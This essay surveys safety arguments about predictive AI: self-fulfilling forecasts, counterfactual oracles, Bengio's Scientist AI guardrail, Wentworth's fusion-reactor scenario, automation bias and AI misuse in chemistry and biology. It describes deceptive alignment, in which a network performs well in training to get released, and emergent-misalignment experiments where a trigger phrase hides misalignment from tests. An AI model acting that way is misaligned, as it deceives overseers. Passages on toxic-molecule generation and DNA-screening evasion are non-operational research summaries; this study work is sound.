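These incentives arise only when the forecast is scored on events that happened after people read it. A model trained on an archive of old bank records can't improve its score by frightening depositors, because the archive already shows which banks failed. In the notation above, *f* is then a constant, and the logarithmic score rewards honest forecasts.

Developers could break this condition without meaning to. Suppose a newspaper group trains ten versions of its forecaster on the same archive, publishes each in a different city for a year, and keeps the one with the best record. If some versions happen to give alarming forecasts that come true because people act on them, the group may keep one of those. It would then have selected for influence, in the same way that a search selects overrated plans, even if none of the ten had the goal of causing a bank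 run.

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explored this possibility in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story about a company whose product predicts anything its customers ask about. The characters disagree over whether the product will learn to make its predictions come true. One argues that it only learns patterns from past data, as the bank model does with its archive. This is true of a single round of training on fixed records, but the argument is weaker once the company trains the product on how its published answers turned out.

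Learning from published answers doesn't always create a reward for steering. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, measures how often runs follow, publishes that frequency as its next forecast, and repeats. Each new forecast is *f* of the previous one, and is the best guess given the last round. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, forecasts that start at 50% move to 47.6% and drift down to 10%, while forecasts that start at 70% move to 71.8% and drift up to 90%. *Performative Prediction* sets out when such retraining converges, and the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes similar results for more general settings, including generative models that learn from their own output.

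Oesterheld and colleagues favour methods of this kind because they lead to honest forecasts without preferring one over another. The starting point determines which forecast the process reaches. This is safer than a process that seeks out the most predictable outcome, but a predictor with no stake in events can still have a large effect on them. When the newspaper's forecast starts at 70%, the depositors still end up with a bank run.

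### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to remove the incentive to steer events. Their *counterfactual oracle* writes its answer, and then a random device decides whether people see it before the event. Usually they do, and the oracle gets no score. Occasionally, say one time in 100, the answer stays hidden until the event is over, and the oracle is scored for accuracy.

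Let *q* be the chance of a bank run if nobody sees the forecast. The oracle's expected reward for reporting *p* is

0.01 × [ *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*) ],

which is highest when *p* = *q*. The function *f* has disappeared, because no answer that anyone reads can earn or lose anything. If *q* is 20%, the oracle reports 20%, even when a report of 97% would cause a run and make it easy to predict.

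The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. In the bank example, publishing 20% lowers the real chance of a run to about 16%, so the published figure is somewhat too high. This may be what people want from a disaster warning. An oracle asked how many people a flood will kill reports the number who would die without the warning, and the city can then evacuate. The design is less useful for questions whose answers depend heavily on people knowing them, such as what price a company should announce.

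The method also has practical requirements. If one answer in 100 is hidden, a developer needs 100 questions to get one score. Each question must have an outcome that people can measure without the oracle's help. The hidden answer must stay hidden, and its absence must not alarm anyone enough to change the outcome.

A less demanding method is to train a predictor normally and ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest such questions as one safeguard, but warn that if the imagined situation contradicts what the predictor has learned, the situation has probability zero, and the probability of anything following from it is undefined. Training then can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the predictor could give any answer without penalty.

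### Goals that nobody put in the score

A clean score does not fully determine what training produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explains why. Training searches through possible settings of a neural network and keeps those that score well. On hard tasks, a setting that scores well may produce a network that itself searches for good outputs according to some internal goal. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Training checks the network's outputs, so the internal goal only has to produce good outputs on the training data.

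A predictor trained on old bank records might learn either to report the most likely outcome or to minimize its recorded error. Both goals produce the same answers on the old records, but after release a predictor with the second goal could reduce its error by causing a bank run. Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse case, *deceptive alignment*, in which a network with a different goal performs well during training so that its developers will release it.

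This argument shows that a harmless score doesn't guarantee a harmless predictor, but not how likely the bad case is. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that their method would make it unlikely, because a theory with a hidden agenda is longer than the same theory without one. In their system, ten extra bits of instructions make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the system has any data. Planning a takeover would also use up computing time that the system needs for accurate predictions. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because a good predictor of human affairs has to model people who plan and deceive, so much of the machinery for planning may be there already.

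The second way a predictive system could come to steer events is by imitating people. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and that text reflects people's desires to stay alive, win arguments and get their way. A model that continues a frightened prisoner's speech will produce pleas for release. The model needs no goal of its own to do this, but software that acts on such text would behave as if it had a goal.

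Reinforcement learning is the most direct way for a predictive system to come to steer events, because it changes a model according to what its outputs achieve. When people rate a chatbot's answers, training favours answers that please the raters, which are not always accurate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this creates pressure to steer people, in addition to whatever drives the model has imitated.

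### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* show that a small change in training can have wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, the assistant answered a user's request with code that had a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. The examples contained no discussion of ethics, politics or AI.

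The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, another language model judged about 20% of its answers to be misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of 48 questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

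Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Because the flawed code was identical, the difference came from what writing it implied about the assistant. The researchers also trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its other answers were misaligned mainly when the phrase was present, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

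Betley and colleagues published an extended account in *Nature* in January 2026, reporting misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, identified internal features in affected models that were associated with morally bad characters. The strongest of these features predicted whether a model would become misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment. These findings fit the imitation account, in which a model has learned many characters from text and the flawed code changes which one it imitates.

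These models were chatbots, and most of the tests measured what they wrote, not whether they influenced events. The experiments don't show that a forecaster trained on bank records will acquire goals. But they do show that training on a narrow task can change more than a model's performance of that task. They also show that one cause can change a model's answers to many unrelated questions in the same direction, which matters for any safety argument that relies on errors being scattered.

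### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build a predictor that closes each of these routes. The 2025 paper describes the design, called *Scientist AI*, without equations. It combines a world model, which proposes theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system keeps several competing theories so that it reports uncertainty when the data are not enough to choose between them.

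Bengio and colleagues intended the system to help scientists, block dangerous actions proposed by AI agents, and help researchers design more capable AI safely. In science, it would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between theories, and people would carry them out. To keep goals from forming, the designers would train it towards a fixed target with a single correct answer to each question, and give it no memory from one question to the next.

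The 2026 paper turned this plan into definitions, requirements and a theorem about the Predictor, the part that makes predictions. It calls the Predictor *disinterested* because training does not reward it for the effects of its answers. The paper's design works in four steps.

A program first rewrites the training data so that each record is either a fact or an act of communication. Measurements, the results of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. In the paper's example, the rewritten data records only that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth constantly accelerates upward. Whether the claim is true is a separate unknown, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence.

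The Predictor is meant to avoid imitating the people whose writing it learns from. An ordinary language model learns to continue a sentence such as "I must not let them switch me off", while the Predictor would treat it as evidence about the person who wrote it. When users ask whether something is true, the Predictor's answer should not depend on what people usually say about it.

**Training without regard to consequences.** The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and a fixed body of data. It gets a perfect training score only if it matches that posterior everywhere. Under *consequence-invariant training*, the effects of deployed answers never influence which model is selected, whether through the score, the updates to the network or the choice between saved versions. This rule would forbid the newspaper group's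 contest between ten cities.

The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. It learns to treat a published answer as an outside intervention, much as a doctor might ask what would happen if a patient took a drug. Training sends no signal back through that answer.

The paper also states the rule formally. For any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart exactly alike. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. A predictor that obeys the symmetry can't push the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally hard towards −5. It could still push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception and say that outsiders would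 find it difficult to test the formal condition by questioning a finished system.

The rule applies within one round of training. Developers may add later events to the next Predictor's training data, including events that the previous Predictor's answers influenced. This process does not reward steering, but it resembles the newspaper that keeps publishing last year's frequency, and a series of honest Predictors could drift towards the 90% bank run.

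When publishing a forecast could affect whether it comes true, ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, decides what to publish. For the bank, it would look for forecasts that the Predictor would still give after taking their publication into account. If it found three, a 10%, 60% and 90% chance of failure, it would choose between them by written rules, such as a preference for the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. The system would then publish 10%, which would help keep the bank open. It would still be steering events, but in a direction that people chose and by rules that they can audit.

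As a guardrail, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if it releases an answer and if it gives no answer. It compares the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds for an event. If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, the odds double and the log-odds rise by 0.69. With a limit of 0.5, the scaffold would withhold the answer.

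Limiting the effect of each answer does not limit their combined effect. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09 and the effects added up, the odds of harm would rise about 8,000-fold, even though every answer would stay under a limit of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must separately check or assume that the whole sequence of answers is acceptable. They also assume that giving no answer is the safe choice, which would be false for a system that warns of floods.

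### What Theorem 5.26 proves

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm, so it could let dangerous answers through if the Predictor systematically underestimated harm. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, bounds the chance that training produces such a Predictor.

It counts a Predictor as dangerous if its answers, even behind the guardrail, raise the log-odds of the specified harm above a chosen limit compared with permanent silence. The ideal Bayesian posterior is the judge of this. The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training scores and uses two quantities:

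- *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random settings, before training.
- *C* is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band.

The theorem says that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The bound holds because the dangerous fraction within each band is at most *R* before training, and training multiplies it by at most *C*. Afterwards the fraction in each band is at most *C* × *R*, and so is the average over the bands. If one random Predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies the fraction by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. If training could multiply it by a million, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

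The theorem therefore assumes that *C* exists but proves nothing about its size. The conclusion depends on *C* and *R* being small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either directly. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to make 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors.

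The calculation for the chatbot depends on the assumption that errors are independent, which the theorem itself does not need. A Predictor that fails to recognise slow psychological pressure as harmful would make all 10,000 errors for one reason. The emergent-misalignment experiments found a similar common cause in chatbots, where training on flawed code changed answers on many subjects. The comparison isn't exact, because those chatbots were built on models that had learned by imitation, and the Scientist AI would not be. But it gives a reason to measure how errors cluster before trusting an estimate of *R*.

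Measuring *R* is hard too. Networks with random settings almost never predict well, so sampling them at random would reveal nothing about the bands with good scores, which are the ones that matter. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching those bands for dangerous Predictors with specialised sampling methods. Finding many would show that *R* is not small, but failing to find any would not prove that *R* is small.

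The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt that *C* is small. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would approach the Bayesian posterior, and the system would be as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result does not depend on *C* or *R*, but it does not cover a Predictor that stops training early, as every real one must.

### Doubts about the target, and the limits of the guarantee

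In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that even an ideal predictor could mislead people. He pointed out that a system that weighs every possible explanation of its data by simplicity will give some weight to strange ones, including worlds whose inhabitants deliberately make accurate predictions for a long time to gain influence over one important answer. If such an explanation ever dominated, a perfect Bayesian predictor would give the inhabitants' chosen answer as its actual best prediction.

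Bengio and colleagues reply that an explanation containing a hidden agent would be longer and therefore less probable. They add that a Predictor that assigned high probability to the agent's existence would also predict harm from it, and the guardrail would then withhold answers. The first reply holds only if the explanation without the agent is shorter, and nobody can calculate the length of either. The second works only if the Predictor's model of the agent includes the agent's plans.

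The 2026 paper reports no trained Scientist AI. Its program for marking data exists only as a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues assume that a network trained on such data would distinguish "this is true" from "people say this is true", and they propose to test this with paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims. They also propose retraining an existing language model on marked data to gather evidence about the method, not to produce the finished system.

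The guarantee covers only danger that arises from the Predictor's own misalignment. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so a Predictor whose data contains no evidence of a hazard may approve an answer that triggers it. It also excludes harm done by people using accurate answers, and it does not settle whether designers have named the right harm to guard against or whether several Predictors that are safe alone remain safe together. The paper also allows developers to use the Predictor inside an agent, where other software chooses the goals and carries out the actions, but it leaves the safety of that agent to future work.

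## What happens when safety depends on the person using the tool

An accurate answer from a system with no aims of its own can still lead to disaster if the person who asked for it misses a danger. Karnofsky's last premise was that a person reads the tool's report and decides what to do. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (AI Alignment Forum, 2020) that this gives little protection once a tool can solve problems its operator doesn't understand.

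### A reactor for the garage

In the scenario, a user asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to the language model GPT-3, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works, he shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. If he had asked, GPT-N would have said yes. People eventually work this out for themselves, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

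The user in the story means well, and GPT-N answers his question correctly. Wentworth draws a general four-step argument from the story.

1. A powerful AI is most valuable on problems too complicated for people to reason about.
2. Those are also the problems whose dangers people are most likely to miss.
3. A tool leaves the checking to its operator, so its safety depends on the operator asking the right questions.
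4. Nobody can recall information once it is public, so a single missed question can do permanent harm.

He compares a tool AI to a table saw, which is safe if its operator uses it safely. That is usually good enough for a saw, because anyone can see what the blade might do. He thinks the operator of a powerful AI is more like a two-year-old playing on top of the saw.

The second step is the weakest, because people who can't solve a problem may still know its usual dangers. Few patients could design a drug, but most know to ask about side effects, and regulators demand trials before a drug goes on sale. The step is most convincing for new technology, where nobody has yet listed what can go wrong. The fourth step is a reply to a proposal to make AI safer by allowing it only actions that people can undo. Giving an answer is also an action, and people can't always undo its effects.

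Some readers questioned the physics. One commenter pointed out that a bomb-maker needs materials as well as a design, that starting a fusion reaction takes a huge amount of electricity, and that governments already watch for unusual power use. He thought gene editing would be an easier route to a weapon of mass destruction. These objections apply to the example, but the argument would work as well with a pathogen.

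Another commenter doubted that a text predictor could design a fusion reactor at all, since most writing about working fusion reactors comes from cranks and novelists. But the commenter also gave a reason to expect careless answers from a predictor that could design one. If 99% of the people able to invent such a reactor saw the danger and kept quiet, only the remaining 1% would publish an article beginning "To make a fusion reactor", so a model continuing that opening would imitate an author who had missed the danger.

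Others thought the story was about access to dangerous technology and suggested keeping the model away from the public. Someone replied in the thread that this was necessary but not enough, because a small group of careful, well-meaning users could also fail to ask about bombs. One reader remarked that the whole discussion could take place without mentioning AI. A human inventor could make the same mistake, but an inventor who spends 20 years on a reactor will probably learn a lot about its hazards along the way, while GPT-N's user might have a design within an hour.

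### Whether a knife is safe

The longest exchange below Wentworth's post began with a commenter who found its conclusion too obvious to state. The commenter wrote that nothing is inherently safe, and that nobody would give a knife to a baby. People who favoured tool AI had usually made the narrower claim that a tool would avoid one class of risk, because it would not optimise at all and so would not optimise against people. A useful argument about the remaining risks would have to show that they were large.

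The scenario counts against the claim that tools are safe by default, but not against the claim that they are safer than agents. An agent told to provide the world with cheap power might have published the plans itself before anyone had a chance to ask questions.

Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by accident, until engineers fixed a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever. He blamed the design, since some pilot was bound to pull the wrong lever eventually. Similarly, he argued, a designer who deals with a hazard runs the risk of failure once, while leaving it to users repeats the risk with every use.

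The commenter accepted the intuition but thought the claim too strong. Accident rates have probably fallen over the last few centuries as people came to understand accidents and took more care. Programmers already use software to find their own mistakes, and large organisations divide the checking among many people. AI systems might eventually have to do most of the safety work, but perhaps not until well after advanced AI arrives, and advanced AI could help people get there. The commenter hoped the dice rolls would become rarer at a roughly exponential rate, which would limit their total number.

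### What repeated use adds up to

Whether Wentworth or his critic is right depends on how the risk changes from one use to the next. If each use carries the same chance *p* of disaster and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at one in 1,000, this comes to 63% after 1,000 uses and 99% after 5,000.

Now suppose that the first use carries the same risk but users learn, so that the risk falls by 1% with each use. The risks of all future uses then add up to

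0.001 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1.

The chance of a disaster can't exceed this sum, so it stays below 10% however long people go on using the tool. (The exact limit is about 9.5%.)

The risk of each use has to fall fast enough to keep the total risk low. If it fell only with the square root of the number of uses, so that the hundredth use was a tenth as risky as the first, the total chance would be 6% after 1,000 uses but 86% after a million. New versions can also raise the total. If a more capable tool arrived after every 200 uses and returned the risk per use to one in 1,000, the total would reach 35% after 1,000 uses and about 99% after 10,000, even if users of each version learned as quickly as before.

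Relying on a designer to catch a hazard once isn't automatically safer than relying on users to catch it each time, because a hazard the designer misses goes into every copy. A designer with a 20% chance of missing the hazard does better than users who never learn, whose chance of missing it at least once reaches 63% over 1,000 uses, but worse than users who learn steadily.

A clean record is poor evidence about whether the risk falls with use. If the risk of disaster starts at 1 in 1,000 per use and never falls, 1,000 uses will pass without a disaster 37% of the time. If it falls by 1% with each use, they will do so about 90% of the time. A clean record therefore favours a falling risk over a constant one by only about 2.5 to 1. Getting better evidence of this kind requires more uses, each of which could cause a disaster.

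Counting near misses would show sooner whether the risk is constant or falling. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every disaster, and that this ratio stays the same as the risk falls. Under a constant risk, people would see about ten near misses in every hundred uses. Under the falling risk, they would see about six in the first hundred, two in the second and one in the third. Someone would have to record the number of uses as well as the near misses, and start a new count for each new version or harder kind of task. The method also fails when harm comes late, as with the fusion reactor, which would have looked like a success until someone built the bomb.

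### How well people check machine advice

These calculations take the operator's reliability as given. Some of the best measurements of that reliability come from medicine, because researchers can give doctors bad advice on written cases and count how many follow it. Accepting an automated recommendation and disregarding the evidence against it is called *automation bias*, a term from aviation research.

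*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Since that gap is averaged over all six cases, the loss on the three with planted errors was probably nearer 28 points.

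The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured an even larger effect. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested grades that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the researchers simulated the product and gave it a high error rate, the results are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

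In other studies the doctors' checking worked much better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone and could change their answers after seeing those from CORA, an assistant that cites medical sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

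Chanda and colleagues also looked at the 48 decisions in which the physician started out right and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. Physicians did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the citations weren't assigned at random, so physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been readier to see support for it. Still, the physicians were checking CORA's citations, and they often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one.

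*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without the help of an image model. In 477 of 5,264 assisted readings (9.1%), a pathologist who had been wrong without the model was right with it, and gains in accuracy outnumbered losses. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written in ordinary practice by specialists who had a chatbot's report on the patient and by specialists who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the specialists were not copying the chatbot, though it doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

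Doctors can also trust a tool too little. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later trial by Everett and colleagues, which tested two ways of working with AI. Doctors diagnosed better with either one than with conventional resources, but they still did not clearly beat the AI alone. If a human check adds no accuracy, the tool's owner has a reason to remove the check beyond the time it takes.

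In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts relied on AI suggestions more when they were short of time, and those with more professional experience relied on them less. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. This supports Wentworth's second step, since a powerful tool is most useful on problems whose answers are hard to verify.

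Relying on a tool may also weaken the skill that a person needs to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system that points out possible polyps during the examination. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the months before the system was introduced with 648 performed without it in the months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

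Doctors in the diagnostic trials had an easier job than the user of GPT-N. They were looking for a wrong answer to a familiar kind of question, whereas GPT-N's answer was right and its user had to notice a question that nobody had asked. A physician's mistake also usually harms one patient, so it makes sense to weigh 110 corrected answers against 23 spoiled ones. That comparison does not work for GPT-N, because a bomb that anyone could build would outweigh 110 good inventions.

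### Whether the decision is the operator's own

An operator who doubts an answer may discuss it with the tool before deciding. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first released in June 2026, reports four experiments on how much such a conversation can change someone's opinion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of persuader they had.

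The AI systems moved opinion about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. Ordinary participants acting as persuaders moved it 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and stood to win prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

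The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

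This complicates Karnofsky's scheme, because a report that shows the tool's reasoning and the alternatives contains many claims. If readers respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are false, a fuller report may make them more confident without improving their judgment. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among the better informed), and people who turn to a tool for help often know little about the subject.

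The experiments show how an AI system can influence a decision when researchers instruct it to persuade, but a tool asked for a reactor design has no such instruction. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. But an operator may act within minutes of reading an answer, and plans posted online stay there even after he changes his mind.

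### Building the warning into the tool

Wentworth would have the system check for dangers instead of relying on the user to do it. Some table saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin, and a design tool could similarly check its own designs for dangers and report them without being asked. GPT-N could already have answered the question about the bomb, so it only needed to bring up the danger itself.

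The hard part is deciding which effects the tool should mention to the user. A cheap home reactor would lower the price of gas, put power-station workers out of a job, warm the garage and bring a bomb within everyone's reach. As in Yudkowsky's example of a plan that erases everyone's music, the tool can pick out the effects worth mentioning only if it has a model of what people care about. Wentworth concludes that the more complex the problems an AI can handle, the more it needs such a model and the more closely its solutions must match what people care about.

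A fixed checklist would be easier to build and wouldn't require a general model of human wishes. After every request for a design, ordinary code around GPT-N could ask it, "Could someone use this to kill many people?" and print the answer next to the plans. That question would have been enough to reveal the danger of the reactor. The guardrail in the Scientist AI design is a similar check. A checklist covers only the dangers its writers thought of, but Wentworth still considers it progress because the designers have to ask the right questions only once.

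One commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* suggested "consent-based helpfulness", in which the system would help only when it was confident that the user wanted the result and understood its consequences. If a user asked for a reactor, the system would keep talking with them until they understood the consequences for society and approved of them. The commenter also considered an agent that learns people's values and infers that they would not want home fusion given those consequences, but objected that it might pursue an inaccurate version of those values, become too sure of that version to accept correction, or manipulate the user. The consent proposal is also open to manipulation, since a long conversation that ends when the user approves is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

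Users also soon learn to ignore warnings if most of them are false. Suppose one design in 1,000 is dangerous, and the tool flags 99% of dangerous designs and 5% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 designs, it will issue about 51 warnings, of which about one is real. For half the warnings to be real, the tool could flag only about one in 1,000 harmless designs.

Even a correct warning can be dangerous, because a user who wants a bomb can learn from it where to find one. The tool could withhold the design instead, as the Scientist AI's guardrail would. In that case, the people who wrote the tool's rules have already made the decision about that reactor for the operator.

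## How narrow scientific tools can be misused

The man in Wentworth's story meant well and overlooked a danger. Someone who wants to do harm can ask the same tool the same question, and an accurate answer will help him just as much. The best evidence about this risk comes from biology and chemistry, where scientists already use AI systems that are both passive and narrow. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" systems trained on biological data. One tool might predict a protein's shape, and another might propose molecules that could become drugs. Each tool only gives an answer, and a scientist decides whether to make anything. These tools would be among the safest AI systems if being passive and narrow were enough to make a system safe.

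### One prediction, two uses

A tool that helps people avoid a harm needs accurate information about that harm, and the same information can help someone cause it. For example, drug developers train models to predict which substances are poisonous so that they can rule them out. Someone looking for a poison could use the same predictions to pick the substances most likely to be toxic.

In the notation used earlier, a tool combines a prediction *f* with a score P that represents what the user wants. Most of the data and effort go into *f*, and an accurate *f* works as well with a harmful P as with a helpful one.

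Tools for vaccine research can also be misused. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a project page from the American policy institute RAND, mentions tools that predict which mutations might help a dangerous virus evade immunity. Vaccine makers want these predictions to prepare for the next variant, but someone hoping to make an outbreak worse would want them too.

Using these tools to cause harm is harder than using them for legitimate research. Someone who knows that a substance would be poisonous still needs the materials, equipment and skill to make it, and an honest laboratory can get these more easily than a secret one.

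### A drug search turned towards harm

In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for drugs, prepared a talk on how people might misuse its technology. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company gave the talk at Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference held every two years on scientific trends that could threaten national security.

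The company had a program that generated molecules and guided the search towards promising drugs. For the talk, Fabio Urbina and colleagues had it favour toxic molecules instead. This took only small changes, and the program designed deadly substances in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) gives the number of candidates as 40,000. The program rated thousands of its designs as at least as toxic as a known nerve agent, according to *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022), an interview with two of the researchers.

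Urbina's team did not make or test any of the molecules, or work out whether anyone could make them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) therefore calls the result a computational proof.

The 40,000 molecules are therefore only predicted to be toxic. Renz and colleagues' work on drug design showed that searching for high-scoring molecules turns up ones whose scores are too high, and a search for toxicity should do the same. Many of the candidates may be less dangerous than predicted. But even if 99% of them were errors, 400 would remain. Finding those 400 would take laboratory work, so the demonstration shows how easily someone could generate a list of candidates but is much weaker evidence about how easily they could produce a weapon.

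The program worked correctly. Its operators asked for something harmful, and it searched for that as efficiently as it had searched for medicines. It did not misinterpret the request, exploit a flaw in its score, or have a goal of its own. The researchers published their findings in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and briefed the White House's science office because they thought others in drug discovery had given the risk too little attention.

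### Checking orders for DNA

Making a protein that was designed on a computer usually requires ordering the DNA that encodes it from a company. Many of these companies screen orders with software that looks for proteins of concern. This makes DNA synthesis a good place to stop a dangerous design, if the software recognises it.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source design software to create altered versions of known dangerous proteins and tested whether screening systems would detect them. The group included researchers at Microsoft and at DNA suppliers. According to heise online's *Study*, they submitted more than 75,000 altered versions to four commercial screening systems. Thousands went undetected. The makers of screening methods had not necessarily designed them to catch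 engineered sequences, as Eric Horvitz, one of the researchers, explains on his page about the work, *The Paraphrase Project*.

The researchers then helped the software suppliers update their systems and repeated the test. The updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication. This figure can't be compared directly with the "thousands" missed before the update, because "thousands" refers to all the variants, while the 97% refers only to those most likely to work like the original protein. All the proteins were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have done anything in a living body.

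The repair improved a check at a later step and left the design tools unchanged. A later check is useful when thousands of people already have copies of a tool, but it needs regular updating as the tools improve. In a response collected by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, one expert described the harder problem of predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous. Updating the software to recognise altered versions of existing proteins doesn't solve that problem.

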